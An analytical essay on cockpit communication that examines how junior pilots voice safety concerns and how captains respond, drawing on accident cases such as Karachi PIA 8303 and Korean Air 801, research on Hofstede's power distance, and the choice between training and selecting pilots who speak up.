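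A good average score can hide the exchange that mattered. The example of the best possible response comes from United 173, the Portland crash. The engines were already flaming out when the captain said "declare a mayday", and the flight engineer's earlier hint about fuel had changed nothing. This captain would be rated very differently if the scoring gave more weight to the last moment when the crew could still have landed safely.

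Kalitta 808 stalled on approach and crashed. The flight engineer had first remarked that they weren't getting their airspeed back, and then told the crew to keep it up. The captain was searching for a strobe light he needed to find the runway, and asked where it was. The second warning failed even though it was an instruction. Nothing in the exchange suggests that the captain resented being corrected. He seems to have been too absorbed in looking for the light to take the warning in, and a course on respecting junior colleagues might not fix that problem.

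Noort and colleagues report that juniors' warnings got worse responses than captains' warnings. This fits the other research, but the printed statistics are inconsistent. An F statistic of 1.345 with 1 and 229 degrees of freedom means a difference this large would arise by chance about 25 per cent of the time, but the paper gives 0.2 per cent. A misprint may explain this, since the printed effect size is large. The researchers have released the coded data, so anyone can rerun the test.

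They also report that crews voiced fewer concerns when earlier ones had met with a poor response. The analysis compares whole transcripts, so it can't show which came first. The association is also weak, with listening explaining about 4 per cent of the variation in speaking up, and its direction is unclear. Higher scores are better on the scale as described, so the negative coefficient would mean that crews spoke up less when they were heard well. The researchers may have reversed the scale for this test without saying so. If they didn't, people may simply have stopped repeating a warning once someone had dealt with it. The experiments in which a surgeon or research assistant discouraged comments are better evidence that a bad reception silences people.

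### What changed after 1981

Noort and colleagues compared accidents before and after 1981, which they took as the approximate start of CRM. They had expected crews to speak up about safety more after that date, but found that they did so less, although listening improved. They suggest that crews may have spoken up less because captains who respond the first time don't need to be told again, and because some well-trained crews avoided an accident altogether and so were not in the sample.

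Both explanations are possible, but the year of an accident is a poor guide to whether the crew had been trained. Airlines adopted CRM at different times, and the transcripts don't show which crews had taken a course. Over the same decades the flight engineer disappeared, which left one junior in the cockpit instead of two. The statistics for better listening have the same fault as those for juniors and captains. The printed F value would arise by chance about 20 per cent of the time, whereas the paper reports less than 0.1 per cent, and it prints identical figures for two different tests.

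The decline in speaking up may partly reflect how much of each flight the transcripts cover. The fitted line falls by 0.7 percentage points a year, or 28 points over forty years, which seems too steep for training alone to explain. Warnings made up only 14 per cent of the speaking turns in the average transcript, half the size of that fall. Older recorders kept about thirty minutes of sound, and newer ones keep two hours. A longer recording includes more routine talk, so warnings make up a smaller share of it even if the crew gives the same number. The researchers scored 1,090 responses to warnings, which suggests that warnings made up only about 8 per cent of speaking turns across all the transcripts combined. That is lower than the 14 per cent for the average transcript, as it would be if the short transcripts consisted mostly of the emergency.

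According to the paper's abstract, voice and listening changed only at airlines from countries with low power distance, where people are less accepting of unequal authority. The results section has a weaker claim, that the decline in voice was "especially strong" there. CRM began in the United States and the Netherlands, which both score fairly low on power distance, so the difference could reflect longer experience with the training as well as culture.

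Power distance was also linked to who spoke up. In countries where it was high, captains raised more of the concerns and juniors fewer, while the total hardly changed. Noort and colleagues measured it with Hofstede's national index, a contested measure, for the country where each airline was registered. Where the index was 50 points higher, half its scale, the odds that a junior's turn contained a warning were lower by a factor of about 1.5, equivalent to a fall from 14 per cent of turns to about 10 per cent. The coefficient for captains implies odds about a third higher over the same 50 points. Power distance had almost no relationship with how crews responded to juniors, although the researchers had expected captains in countries with high power distance to be worse listeners.

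### A better way to code responses

The scale from −1 to 2 gives disagreement the lowest score, even when the person who raised the concern is wrong. A captain who considers a mistaken warning and explains why he rejects it scores lower than one who doesn't hear it. In *Safety listening in organizations* (2025), Alyssa Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie later took a different approach. They found 36 terms and definitions for responses to safety concerns, most about the listener's motives, and proposed defining safety listening by what the listener does.

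For *Safety listening in high-risk situations* (2025), Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie read 45 transcripts of crashes and near misses, a third of which ended without deaths or damage. They argue that good listeners engage with a concern, which helps the team reach a shared and accurate picture of the danger. The coding method they developed from this work, EARS, has six categories. Four count as engagement: implementing the request, declining it, asking a question and adding information. The other two are dismissing the concern and "token listening", which means agreeing but not acting accordingly.

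*The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) uses US Airways 1549, which lost its engines to birds in 2009, to illustrate why declining a suggestion can be good listening. When a controller offered the captain a runway, he answered that they were unable to use it and might end up in the Hudson River. He landed there, and everyone survived. The paper's example of token listening is from 1962, when a South African crew told a controller that they were descending but stayed at the same altitude and collided with another aircraft.

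EARS also records what happens after a bad response. The speaker may escalate, or a third person may reinforce the warning. For example, the crew of Air Canada 759 had mistakenly lined up with a taxiway where four aircraft were waiting. They told the controller they could see lights on the runway, and he assured them it was empty. A pilot on the taxiway then asked over the radio where "this guy" was going, and the controller told the Air Canada crew to abandon the landing. In a modern two-pilot cockpit, a first officer whose captain dismisses a warning has no third person there to reinforce it.

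Three coders tested EARS on 110 transcripts, and their overall agreement was good, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was much lower for the categories that matter most to a rebuffed first officer, at 0.24 for declining, 0.21 for token listening and 0.19 for dismissing. One coder found 51 cases of declining, another found 72 and the third found only two. Dismissals were also rare, and no coder found more than 16, whereas each found about 1,600 cases of implementing. Coders using EARS can therefore recognise fairly reliably that a crew is dealing with a problem, but not yet that someone has been rebuffed. Many of the exchanges are between pilots and controllers, who differ in role more than in rank.

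In her doctoral thesis, *Safety listening*, Pandolfo (2025) applied the method to 412 incidents. She found that safety listening restored a team's understanding of the situation after it had broken down, and that this made the outcome less severe. Because her data include near misses as well as crashes, they allow a comparison between warnings that succeeded and warnings that failed, which the 172 accidents did not. The thesis is closed to the public until February 2028, and its abstract does not give the size of the effect.

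The link between listening and severity doesn't prove that better listening would have saved the worst flights, for two reasons. First, a problem that unfolds slowly is easier to survive and leaves more time for questions and answers, so mild outcomes and good listening may occur together even if listening made no difference. Second, coders sometimes can't identify token listening without knowing how the flight ended. For example, a pilot who says he can see the other aircraft sounds attentive unless the coder knows he then collided with it. If coders use the outcome to judge the listening, some of the link comes from the coding itself.

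### Karachi, 22 May 2020

The crash of Pakistan International Airlines flight 8303 shows how a crew can speak up without the junior pilot challenging the captain. The Airbus A320, flying from Lahore, crashed in a residential area near Karachi airport, killing nearly everyone on board. The final report, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Board of Pakistan's *Accident of Pakistan International Airlines Flight PIA 8303* (2023), is dated April 2023 but became public only in February 2024.

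The aircraft came in too high and too fast. FlightGlobal reports that overspeed warnings were sounding because the crew had extended the flaps before slowing down enough. The first officer asked the captain whether they should fly an orbit, a full circle that would have given them time to lose height. The captain said no and took over the controls. The controller also offered an orbit, and the captain replied, "we are comfortable, and we can make it, Inshallah", according to The Friday Times' *PK8303*.

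More alerts followed, including "pull up" warnings, and cockpit indications showed that the landing gear was still retracted. The crew continued, landed the aircraft on its engines, and took off again for another attempt. According to AeroInside's *PIA A320 at Karachi on May 22nd 2020, impacted residential area*, the scrape had caused both engines to lose their oil, and they failed during the climb.

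Under Noort and colleagues' scheme, the question about an orbit would probably count as safety voice and the captain's answer as a rejection. But according to The Friday Times' *2020 PIA Crash In Karachi Was Due To Pilot Error*, the investigators found that the first officer failed to challenge the captain on the aircraft's path or when someone selected the wrong modes. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the first officer took the first step of a graded challenge and the investigators faulted him for not going further. As at Lubbock, he was flying, asked a question when he could have announced a decision, and lost the controls to the captain.

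The airline could also have found out about this captain from recorded flight data, without relying on his first officers. The recordings from his previous twelve months contained many alerts for high, fast or steep approaches. He had continued several unstable approaches and had never gone around. But the airline was analysing less than 5 per cent of its flight data.

### When the junior is blunt and the captain carries on

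Clear wording is sometimes not enough, so a plain "go around" might not have saved the Karachi flight. James Albright, the pilot who runs Code 7700, has collected cases in which a first officer said those words and the captain overruled or ignored the call. He chose these cases because the call failed, so they can't show how often that happens.

Air India Express flight 812 was far too high on its approach to Mangalore in May 2010, and the first officer asked, "Go around?" He called for a go-around again and added that the approach was unstable. Just before touchdown he called for it a third time, over the radio. According to passages from the official report quoted by Albright, the captain kept going, landed with about 2,800 feet of runway left and then tried to take off again. The aircraft fell into a gorge, and 158 people died. The first officer had escalated, as graded methods teach,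 but never took control.

The co-pilot of Alitalia flight 404 spoke up and began to act, but the captain overruled him. In November 1990 the co-pilot was flying the approach to Zurich, with 831 hours' experience against the captain's 10,193. A faulty receiver indicated to both pilots that they were on the correct path when they were far below it. The co-pilot saw how low they were, called "Go around" and raised the nose to start one. The captain said "No, no, no, no" and told him to stay on the glide path. The co-pilot complied, and the aircraft hit a hill nineteen seconds after he had started the go-around, killing all 46 people on board. The investigators calculated that the go-around would have worked if the captain had not interrupted it.

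The crew of CommuteAir flight 4339 had a similar exchange at Roanoke, Virginia, in September 2025. The first officer had told the captain that they were too high. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2025), which is subject to change and is quoted by WTVR (2025), the first officer called for a go-around after they crossed the runway markings, "but the captain continued". The first officer called for one again about halfway down the runway. The jet ran off the end into a bed of crushable material designed to stop aircraft, and none of the 53 people on board were hurt.

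Albright advises crews to agree before the approach that either pilot can order a go-around and that the other cannot overrule it. An unnecessary go-around uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, so the captain loses little by accepting the rule. The rule would also have covered the Alitalia co-pilot, who needed the captain not to interfere for nineteen seconds.

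## How much does national culture matter?

A rule that either pilot can order a go-around helps only if first officers are willing to use it, and some researchers think their willingness depends partly on the country they come from. Surveys show that pilots in some countries accept a captain's authority more readily than pilots in others. It is less clear how many accidents this deference causes, because countries with more deferential employees also tend to be poorer, and flying is riskier where there is less money for runways, maintenance and training.

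### How Hofstede's index works

Most of this research uses the power distance index of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who surveyed IBM's employees around the world in the 1960s and 1970s. The index combines the answers to three questions. The first asks how often employees are afraid to disagree with their managers, on a scale from 1 (very frequently) to 5 (very seldom). The other two describe four types of manager, and ask which type the respondent has and which he or she would prefer. Hofstede's formula for a country is:

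PDI = 135 − 25A + B − C

A is the average answer to the first question. B is the percentage of people who describe their manager as autocratic or paternalistic, and C is the percentage who would prefer a manager who consults them before deciding. If A is 3, B is 50 and C is 40, the country scores 70. The constant of 135 puts most countries between 0 and 100, although Malaysia scores 104.

The index is calculated from percentages, so it can't produce a score for one person. If half the employees in a country call their managers autocratic, a first officer from that country could belong to either half. The index may help an airline decide what to cover in a course for 500 pilots, but it is a poor predictor of what one of them will say to a captain.

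The scores are also less precise than they look. They were first based on the staff of one company, decades ago, and some cover a whole region. *Culture and Plane Crashes* (Enomoto and Geisler, 2017) lists the same score of 80 for eleven Arab countries, from Mauritania to Yemen, and uses the West Africa score for Nigeria.

A deeper objection came from inside the industry. Mumaw and Holder (2002), in *What Do Cultural Dimensions Reveal about Flight Deck Operations?*, say Boeing wanted to understand culture because people believed it affected safety. They call the usual approach "essentialism", which means treating culture as a fixed trait that everyone from a country carries into the cockpit. The term came from a review that the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins and two colleagues wrote for Boeing. Hutchins and his colleagues thought accidents depended on the whole system around a crew, including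 regulators, navigation aids, weather forecasts and even the postal service that delivered the charts.

### What pilots in different countries say

*Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, by Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues, describes surveys of more than 15,000 pilots in over twenty countries. The surveys used some of Hofstede's questions and added new ones about flying. Pilots score high on the Command Scale, which runs from 0 to 100, if they accept autocratic leaders and think that juniors should not question superiors. None of the 22 national averages was above 50. The highest were in Morocco, the Philippines, Taiwan and Brazil, and the lowest were in Ireland, Denmark and Norway.

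Merritt tested whether Hofstede's results held for 9,400 male airline pilots in 19 countries. Her power distance scores correlated at 0.87 with his, which is high given that pilots everywhere do much the same job with the same equipment. She got the best results when she did not keep strictly to Hofstede's questions and formulas. That freedom may have raised the correlation, but the correlation is still good evidence that pilots bring some of their country's attitudes to work.

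Pilots also bring the attitudes of their profession. In all 19 countries for which Helmreich and colleagues report the answers, pilots averaged at least 4.5 out of 5 on "I like my job". Pilots everywhere also tended to think that they could leave personal problems behind and make decisions as well in an emergency as on a normal flight. A captain of any nationality who believes this has little reason to want a first officer's help.

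Airlines also differ. At one, 68 per cent of pilots thought management would act on their safety suggestions, compared with 19 per cent at another. The two airlines may have been in different countries, so nationality could explain some of the gap. But pilots who expect their managers to ignore them have a reason to keep quiet that is unrelated to respect for elders.

National differences also don't always follow Hofstede's scores. *Difference in attitudes toward Crew Resource Management based on nationality* surveyed the multinational crews of NATO's E-3A radar aircraft. Nationalities differed significantly on three of five questions on topics such as teamwork and taking criticism, but the differences did not match Hofstede's scores. Attitudes may not predict behaviour either. Fischer and Orasanu's European first officers were blunter in writing than the surveys had led them to expect. In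 Noort and colleagues' accident recordings, however, juniors did raise fewer of the concerns where power distance was high.

### Korean Air and the Guam crash

The best-known argument that culture causes crashes is the journalist Malcolm Gladwell's account of Korean Air in *The Ethnic Theory of Plane Crashes*, a chapter of his book *Outliers* (2008). Between 1988 and 1998, the airline lost 4.79 aircraft per million departures, more than seventeen times United's rate of 0.27. Gladwell thinks its junior crew were too deferential to warn captains plainly. Korean has six levels of address for different relationships, and he says Koreans expect the listener, not the speaker, to work out what a remark means, which works badly when the listener is exhausted.

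Gladwell's main example is flight 801, a Boeing 747 that hit a hill while approaching Guam in August 1997, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service. The captain, who had said he was sleepy, planned to land by sight. More than twenty minutes before the crash, the first officer asked, "Don't you think it rains more? In this area, here?" Later the flight engineer remarked that the weather radar had helped them a lot. In Gladwell's interpretation, both remarks were coded warnings that the captain needed a backup plan, but he was too tired to decode them.

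The Korean-American blog Ask a Korean attacked this account in *Culturalism, Gladwell, and Airplane Crashes* (2013). One complaint was that Gladwell's list of the airline's earlier disasters includes two aircraft that Soviet fighters shot down and one that North Korean agents bombed. That is a fair criticism of the list, but all three incidents happened before 1988, so they don't affect the comparison with United.

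The blog's point about rank is harder to answer. The flight engineer was 58 and the captain 42, and age matters a great deal in Korean manners. Both the engineer and the first officer had graduated from the air force academy, which carries more prestige than the captain's route into flying. Korean culture gave the captain some reasons to defer to his juniors, so knowing only that Korea is hierarchical isn't enough to predict who in this cockpit would have been afraid to challenge whom.

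The transcript also gives less support to the idea of coded warnings than Gladwell suggests. The New Inquiry's *according to Gladwell's own logic, why should we believe anything Gladwell says?* reprints lines he left out, which come just before the question about rain. In them, the crew are already discussing a request to deviate twenty miles to the left as they descend, so the first officer seems to be joining a conversation about the weather rather than working up the courage to start one.

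Ask a Korean also points out that about 90 per cent of the cockpit conversation was in English, and says that only idle chat was in Korean. The second claim isn't quite right, because the question about rain was in Korean too.

The last half-minute is better evidence of a failure to challenge. According to the times in Gladwell's chapter, an automatic voice called out 500 feet about 26 seconds before the impact, when nobody could see the runway. The first officer took another 19 seconds to call for a missed approach, though he did so in plain words. The captain agreed about four seconds later, too late to clear the hill. Deference might explain the delay, but the crew also seem to have been confused, since they thought they were still well above the ground.

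Gladwell writes that the first officer could have saved the aircraft by seizing the controls when he made that call. According to the blog, the investigators had said only that it was "possible" the aircraft "might" have cleared the hill.

The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* gives the probable cause as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other two men's failure to monitor and cross-check him. The contributing factors it lists are the captain's fatigue, Korean Air's inadequate training, and the FAA's decision to inhibit a system that warns controllers when an aircraft is too low. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300* attributes that decision to concerns about the system's reliability. The statement of cause does not mention Korean culture, and "failure to monitor" again covers both missing an error and noticing one but keeping quiet.

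The finding on training is a problem for Gladwell's argument. According to National Geographic (2013), he told *Fortune* in 2008 that the airline's problem had been a hierarchical culture, not old planes or poor crew training. But his own chapter quotes a leaked audit from the late 1990s that criticised training standards and described crews reading newspapers in flight, positioned to hide a warning light.

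In a reply that another site reposted as *Malcolm Gladwell's Reponse To The Culturalism Post* (2018), Gladwell said the central issue in the Guam crash was the captain's commitment to a visual landing, and denied claiming that speaking English had solved everything. Ask a Korean (2013) answered that Gladwell had interviewed many pilots about the crash but not one Korean.

### The Stansted crash

Korean Air lost another 747, a freighter, just after take-off from London Stansted in December 1999. The captain's attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, had stopped showing roll correctly. The previous crew had reported the fault, but the ground engineer did not fix it. The reporter David Kaminski-Morrow explains that the display showed the wings level while the aircraft was in a dangerously steep left bank. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2004), a system that compares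 the two pilots' displays warned the captain and first officer, and so did the flight engineer. The aircraft was banked nearly 90 degrees when it hit the ground, and all four men on board died.

The flight engineer who spoke up was neither senior nor old. Flight Safety Australia's *The bonfire of the inadequacies* gives the engineer's age as 38, the captain's as 57 and the first officer's as 33. Anyone who argues that Korean juniors are too respectful to warn a captain has to explain why this engineer did.

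In *Aircraft Accident Report No 3/2003* (2003), the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch could not determine whether the first officer had failed to monitor the aircraft's bank angle or had noticed it and said nothing. It still recommended that Korean Air adapt imported training material to suit Korean crews. This gives some official support to considering culture in training, although the immediate causes of the accident were a faulty instrument, a misdirected repair and two pilots who did not respond to warnings.

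### What changed at Korean Air

Korean Air's record improved sharply after 1999. In 2000 it hired David Greenberg from Delta to run flight operations. He tested every crew's English, required fluency and brought in a Boeing subsidiary, which took over training and conducted it in English. Gladwell thinks English let pilots avoid the hierarchy built into Korean speech. But the airline was also under pressure because Delta and Air France had suspended their partnerships with it, the US Army had forbidden its staff to fly with it, and the FAA had downgraded South Korea's safety rating.

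Korean Air's recovery can't show how much the cultural changes contributed, because too much else changed at the same time. New managers, better instructors and the threat of losing access to foreign airspace could each have made the airline safer without changing how anyone addressed a captain. An airline that people study because of a terrible decade will also usually do better in the next one, since part of its bad record was bad luck.

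The airline recovered without replacing its Korean pilots with foreigners. Greenberg later took several of its former flight engineers, men in their fifties who had spent up to eighteen years at the bottom of the hierarchy, to a new cargo company, where he says they learned to take the initiative alongside Western crews. This is one manager's account of people he chose himself, but it suggests that people can become less deferential even after a long career of deferring to others.

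Deference persisted in Korean aviation. When an Asiana aircraft crashed at San Francisco in 2013, a trainee captain was flying it under an instructor's supervision. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the accident report's conclusion that deference to authority "likely played some role" in the trainee's failure to start a go-around. The American first officer at Lubbock had also deferred to a more experienced captain, so the finding doesn't show that Korean pilots are more likely to defer.

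### Comparing accident rates between countries

Comparing many countries might show whether power distance makes accidents more likely, which a single crash can't. Soeters and Boer (2000), in *Culture and flight safety in military aviation*, compared aircraft losses per 10,000 flying hours in the air forces of 14 NATO countries. According to Enomoto and Geisler's summary, losses were higher in countries with greater power distance and lower in more individualistic ones. The results were similar after allowing for the share of losses due to mechanical failure.

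Air forces in one alliance are easier to compare than the world's airlines, but with only 14 countries, even a correlation of 0.5 would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The study also did not adjust for national income or weather.

Enomoto and Geisler counted plane accidents in 68 countries from 1970 to 2012, leaving out hijackings and most attacks. They used a regression to estimate how the count varied with the number of flights, income per head, weather and a country's score on one of Hofstede's dimensions. Power distance remained statistically significant. Each extra point was associated with about half an accident more over the 43 years, so a country that scored 20 points higher would have about ten more.

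An increase of one standard deviation in power distance went with 0.06 of a standard deviation more accidents, compared with 0.98 for flights. Income had an effect of about the same size as power distance, in the opposite direction. The United States had 1,335 accidents, which greatly inflates the standard deviation, so an effect that looks tiny in standardised terms can still be large for most countries. The median country had 23 accidents, so an extra ten would be a lot.

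Both ways of stating the effect depend on a poor model. The regression adds the same ten accidents to a country with a few hundred thousand flights as to one with hundreds of millions. Its published coefficients imply that Qatar, which is very rich and has few flights, should have had roughly minus 34 accidents. (It had three.)

The controls are weak too. Income is meant to stand in for airport spending and education, but it correlated at only 0.14 with airport investment, 0.05 with airport maintenance and 0.19 with education. If deferential countries also have worse airports than other countries with similar incomes, the analysis will attribute the effect of those airports to power distance. Bad weather is measured by precipitation in a country's freezing months, which is zero for the United States and excludes tropical storms like those around Guam. The lack of a significant effect is therefore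 weak evidence that weather doesn't matter.

Gladwell says a ranking of 19 countries by their pilots' power distance closely matches the ranking of countries by plane crashes. The five countries at each end of his list also appear in Enomoto and Geisler's data.

| Country | Pilots' power distance, rank of 19 | Accidents per million flights, 1970–2012 | Income per head (2011 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
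| Brazil | 1 | 12.2 | 11,600 |
| South Korea | 2 | 2.6 | 20,800 |
| Morocco | 3 | 11.0 | 5,000 |
| Mexico | 4 | 15.7 | 14,200 |
| Philippines | 5 | 27.0 | 4,600 |
| United States | 15 | 4.5 | 44,800 |
| Ireland | 16 | 2.0 | 36,200 |
| South Africa | 17 | 11.2 | 10,200 |
| Australia | 18 | 3.9 | 35,100 |
| New Zealand | 19 | 3.9 | 28,000 |

The deferential countries mostly have higher accident rates, but South Korea and South Africa don't fit this pattern. Income separates the high rates from the low ones in all ten countries. Those above 20,000 dollars a head have fewer than five accidents per million flights, and those below 15,000 have more than ten. The rates are rough because the accident counts include corporate jets and military transports, while the flight counts include only airlines. South Korea's low figure also covers four decades, so it is weak evidence about Korean Air's safety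 in the 1990s.

South Korea's place near the top of the list also depends on the measure. Its pilots came sixth of 22 on the Command Scale. On Hofstede's original index, South Korea scores 60, and 40 of the 68 countries in Enomoto and Geisler's data score higher, including France and Belgium.

The eleven Arab countries all have the same power distance score, yet their accident rates range from 2.8 per million flights in Qatar to 135 in Sudan, so power distance leaves much of the variation unexplained. It may well add to the risk, but these studies can't separate its effect from other differences between rich and poor countries, or from individualism, which predicted accidents about equally well.

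### A mixed crew: Air India Express 812

The index is still harder to apply when the two pilots come from different countries. On Air India Express flight 812, which overran the runway at Mangalore in 2010, the captain was a British citizen of Serbian origin and the first officer was Indian. *Cockpit Culture Clash* (Pierobon, 2026) quotes the official report, in which investigators blamed a steep authority gradient. They thought it came from the captain's "authoritative style" and the first officer's wish to avoid conflict, and added that "socio-cultural factors" appeared to have played a role.

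India scores 77 for power distance and Britain 35. India's score fits the report's description of the first officer as submissive, though that description is a little harsh, since he called for a go-around three times. But Britain's score would suggest that the captain, who held a British passport, welcomed questions. The Italian co-pilot at Zurich and the first officer at Roanoke also called for go-arounds without success, so an Indian upbringing isn't needed to explain why this first officer's calls failed.

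### Adapting the training

Helmreich and colleagues report that even within the United States, a CRM course bought from another airline had less effect than one an airline designed for itself. American courses had much worse results abroad, because they often conflicted with what pilots there thought was proper. Telling junior crew to be more assertive may achieve little where they regard questioning a superior as disrespectful.

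The same countries may be more receptive to other parts of CRM. Pilots from group-minded cultures may accept teamwork more easily than Americans, some of whom still admire the lone aviator. Pilots in Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines also scored highest on Helmreich and colleagues' Rules and Order scale, which measures belief in written procedures and in never breaking an organisation's rules. A trainer there could present challenging the captain as a way of following the rules, since a first officer who stays silent during an unstable approach is breaking one.

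A trainer can also present challenging the captain as an act of loyalty. If everyone makes errors, a first officer who catches one is protecting the captain from an accident and the disgrace that would follow. The first officer doesn't have to see the captain as an equal, only to believe that a good subordinate helps the captain avoid a crash. This is one attraction of treating CRM as error management, an approach Helmreich and colleagues hoped pilots of every nationality could accept.

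Both approaches have limits. Procedures don't cover every danger, and Helmreich and colleagues suspect that pilots attached to rules may be less inventive when something new happens. Pilots from countries with high power distance also relied more on automation, perhaps because some treated the computer as another superior they should not question. Loyalty can also discourage a challenge if the first officer thinks being loyal means not embarrassing the captain.

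Some airlines now employ pilots of too many nationalities to design a course around each one. Avion Express, which supplies aircraft and crews to other airlines, has pilots of about 50 nationalities. Its chief pilot told Pierobon that the airline checks applicants' English in interviews and simulator sessions, and gives crews two CRM courses a year, one for pilots alone and one with cabin crew. Instructors present real situations and watch whether people decide alone or together. The airline also tries to include a Spanish speaker in the crew when flying to places where ground staff speak little English.

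Air New Zealand's training manager prefers to focus on how expert crews share information and work as a team, rather than on cultural differences in attitudes to hierarchy. He says few events at the airline have a multicultural element, and most of those also involve a more ordinary problem, such as poor workload management. His courses aim for an open atmosphere that still "respects and supports the role of authority".

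An instructor who assesses behaviour doesn't have to guess how a pilot's nationality will affect it. The instructor can check whether the first officer called the unstable approach and whether the captain went around, and can hold a Dane and a Filipino to the same standard. A first officer who finds the call harder to make may just need more practice. But these are the views of people who run or teach such courses, and Pierobon reports no trial comparing these courses with ones built around national culture.

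## Is it better to train people to challenge or to select those who will?

An airline can avoid judging pilots by their nationality and still try to hire individuals who are readier than others to challenge a captain. This works only if that readiness is fairly stable, since a pilot hired at 25 may still need it at 40, and if the airline can measure it before making an offer. Training works only if the behaviour can change, and if the change lasts until the next course and holds up when the pilot is busy or frightened.

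Helmreich made a similar distinction in a paper on cockpit attitudes, stressing that personality is stable and attitudes can be changed. That suggests selecting for personality and training attitudes. But whether a junior crew member challenges a captain depends on both, and on the captain, so the two methods have to be compared by how much more likely each makes a challenge.

### Captains' personalities and their crews

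Psychologists have tried to predict pilots' performance from personality tests since the 1940s, mostly without success. In *Personality Factors in Flight Operations*, Chidester, Kanki and colleagues (1990) thought earlier researchers had mostly made the mistake of predicting who would complete initial flight training. Later flight checks are not much better as a measure of performance, because pilots either pass or fail and hardly anyone fails. Personality also seems to matter less during and just after training than later, when the training's effects begin to fade.

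Chidester and his colleagues therefore tested crews on realistic simulated flights. They gave personality questionnaires to pilots at a large US airline and chose captains who clearly fitted one of three profiles. Each captain flew a Boeing 727 simulator for a day and a half with a first officer and flight engineer assigned at random. All 23 crews had already taken a CRM course. Each day ended with a difficult flight, the first with a jammed stabiliser and the second with a hydraulic failure in bad weather. A retired airline captain, who didn't know the captains' profiles, rated each crew from 1 to 5.

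| Captain's profile | Crew's rating, difficult flight on day one | Crew's rating, difficult flight on day two | Crew's errors per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven and warm towards others | 3.95 | 4.22 | 17.7 |
| Aggressive, impatient and cold | 2.97 | 3.98 | 18.3 |
| Low in drive and prone to complain | 2.90 | 2.90 | 23.2 |

The aggressive captains' crews had nearly caught up with the others by the second day. Perhaps the captains stayed the same and their juniors learned to work around them. But the error counts don't show the same improvement, so the observer may have been responding to the atmosphere in the cockpit. In any case, an airline can't rely on crews having a second day together, since many have only just met.

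Captains who lacked drive had the worst results, worse than the aggressive captains CRM's founders had worried about. But the groups were small, averaging fewer than eight crews. Chidester and colleagues also left out captains with mixed profiles, so the gaps are probably wider than an airline would find among ordinary applicants. They didn't report how often junior crew challenged anyone. The experiment gives airlines a reason to care about who becomes a captain, but they can't use it to predict which first officers will speak up.

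### The pilots whose attitudes got worse

Personality may also limit what a course can do. Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (*How Effective is Cockpit Resource Management Training?*, 1990) gave pilots a 25-item attitude questionnaire before and after CRM training. Average attitudes improved, but some pilots' attitudes got worse, which the researchers called a "boomerang".

| Attitude | Airline crew whose attitude worsened (of 1,371) | US Air Force crew whose attitude worsened (of 882) |
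|---|---|---|
| Communication and coordination | 2.8% | 10.9% |
| Command responsibility | 2.6% | 13.9% |
| Recognising the effects of stress | 14.9% | 16.8% |

Some of these declines must be noise, since people rarely answer the same questionnaire identically twice, and the figures don't include a comparison group that answered twice without taking the course. But they probably aren't all noise, because the pilots whose attitudes worsened also rated the course as less useful than others did and thought it less likely to change their behaviour.

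Helmreich and Wilhelm (1991), in *Outcomes of crew resource management training*, attributed pilots' negative reactions to personality and to group dynamics in the seminar. If a hostile group can turn a pilot against the training, the airline may be able to fix the problem by changing the seminar rather than rejecting the pilot.

*Pilot Personality and Crew Coordination* (Chidester, Helmreich and colleagues, 1991) provides better support for the role of personality. It reports the same three personality profiles in two samples of military pilots, and the profiles predicted how attitudes changed after training. In earlier work by Chidester, pilots who were both driven and warm gained the most from training, and their attitudes were still better up to six months later. Selection and training are therefore less of an either-or choice, because an airline that hires such people may also get more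 from its courses.

A few pilots seem not to respond to any training. Helmreich and colleagues wrote in 1999 that every airline had some pilots who rejected CRM, that any chief pilot could name them, and that remedial training had done little to change them.

### What an airline can measure at hiring

Airlines usually check applicants' flying experience and give them aptitude tests, interviews and a simulator session. Many add a personality questionnaire or a group exercise. None of the studies described here tested whether any of these predicts that a first officer will challenge a captain years later. This would be hard to test because an airline never learns how the applicants it rejected would have behaved.

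In a validation study that Helmreich and colleagues describe, specially trained examiners rated pilots as effective or ineffective cockpit managers, and the attitude questionnaire matched the examiners' rating for more than 90 per cent of them. But telling good managers from bad ones is easier than ranking the many pilots in between. The pilots also had no job at stake, whereas an applicant asked whether juniors should question captains can guess which answer the airline wants. And because attitudes change with training, a good score at 25 is a poor guide to the same pilot's attitudes at 40.

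An airline could get a more direct measure from the simulator session it already runs for applicants. An assessor playing the captain would fly an approach too fast, and a second assessor would record when the applicant spoke up, what they said, and what happened after the captain dismissed the concern. Applicants would still know they were being watched, but they couldn't pass just by agreeing with a statement.

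### Who speaks up in other jobs

Management researchers call speaking up at work with ideas or concerns "voice", and they have studied it far more than anyone has studied first officers. In *Voice and cooperative behavior as contrasting forms of contextual performance*, LePine and Van Dyne (2001) observed 276 people in a laboratory. According to the summary in *Extraversion, Neuroticism, and Employee Voice*, these were American university students, and the more extraverted and conscientious ones spoke up more, while those who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency to worry and get upset, spoke up less.

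More agreeable people were also less likely to object, even though they cooperated more. Airlines have good reasons to hire people who are pleasant to sit beside for ten hours, but if this result holds in cockpits, interview panels that favour them will tend to turn away some of the people most likely to object. Airlines also promote first officers to captain, and the best captains in the simulator were warm as well as driven, so airlines would need people who can be blunt with a superior and later put a junior at ease. Such people exist, but a test for only one of these qualities may miss the other.

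References from previous employers could mislead in the same way. *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine, 2017) found that people who suggested improvements tended to have better job performance, while people who pointed out problems tended to have worse. Managers may mark down people who bring bad news, or people in badly run jobs may have more problems to report. Either way, an airline that hires only people with glowing references may reject some of the people who would point out problems.

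Other meta-analyses measure the correlation between leadership and voice, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. *Could transformational leadership predict employee voice behaviour?* pooled 44 results from 14,473 people and found a correlation of 0.48. Transformational leaders inspire their staff, encourage them to think for themselves and take an interest in each of them. *A meta-analytic structural equation modeling analysis* (2026) found a similar correlation of 0.46.

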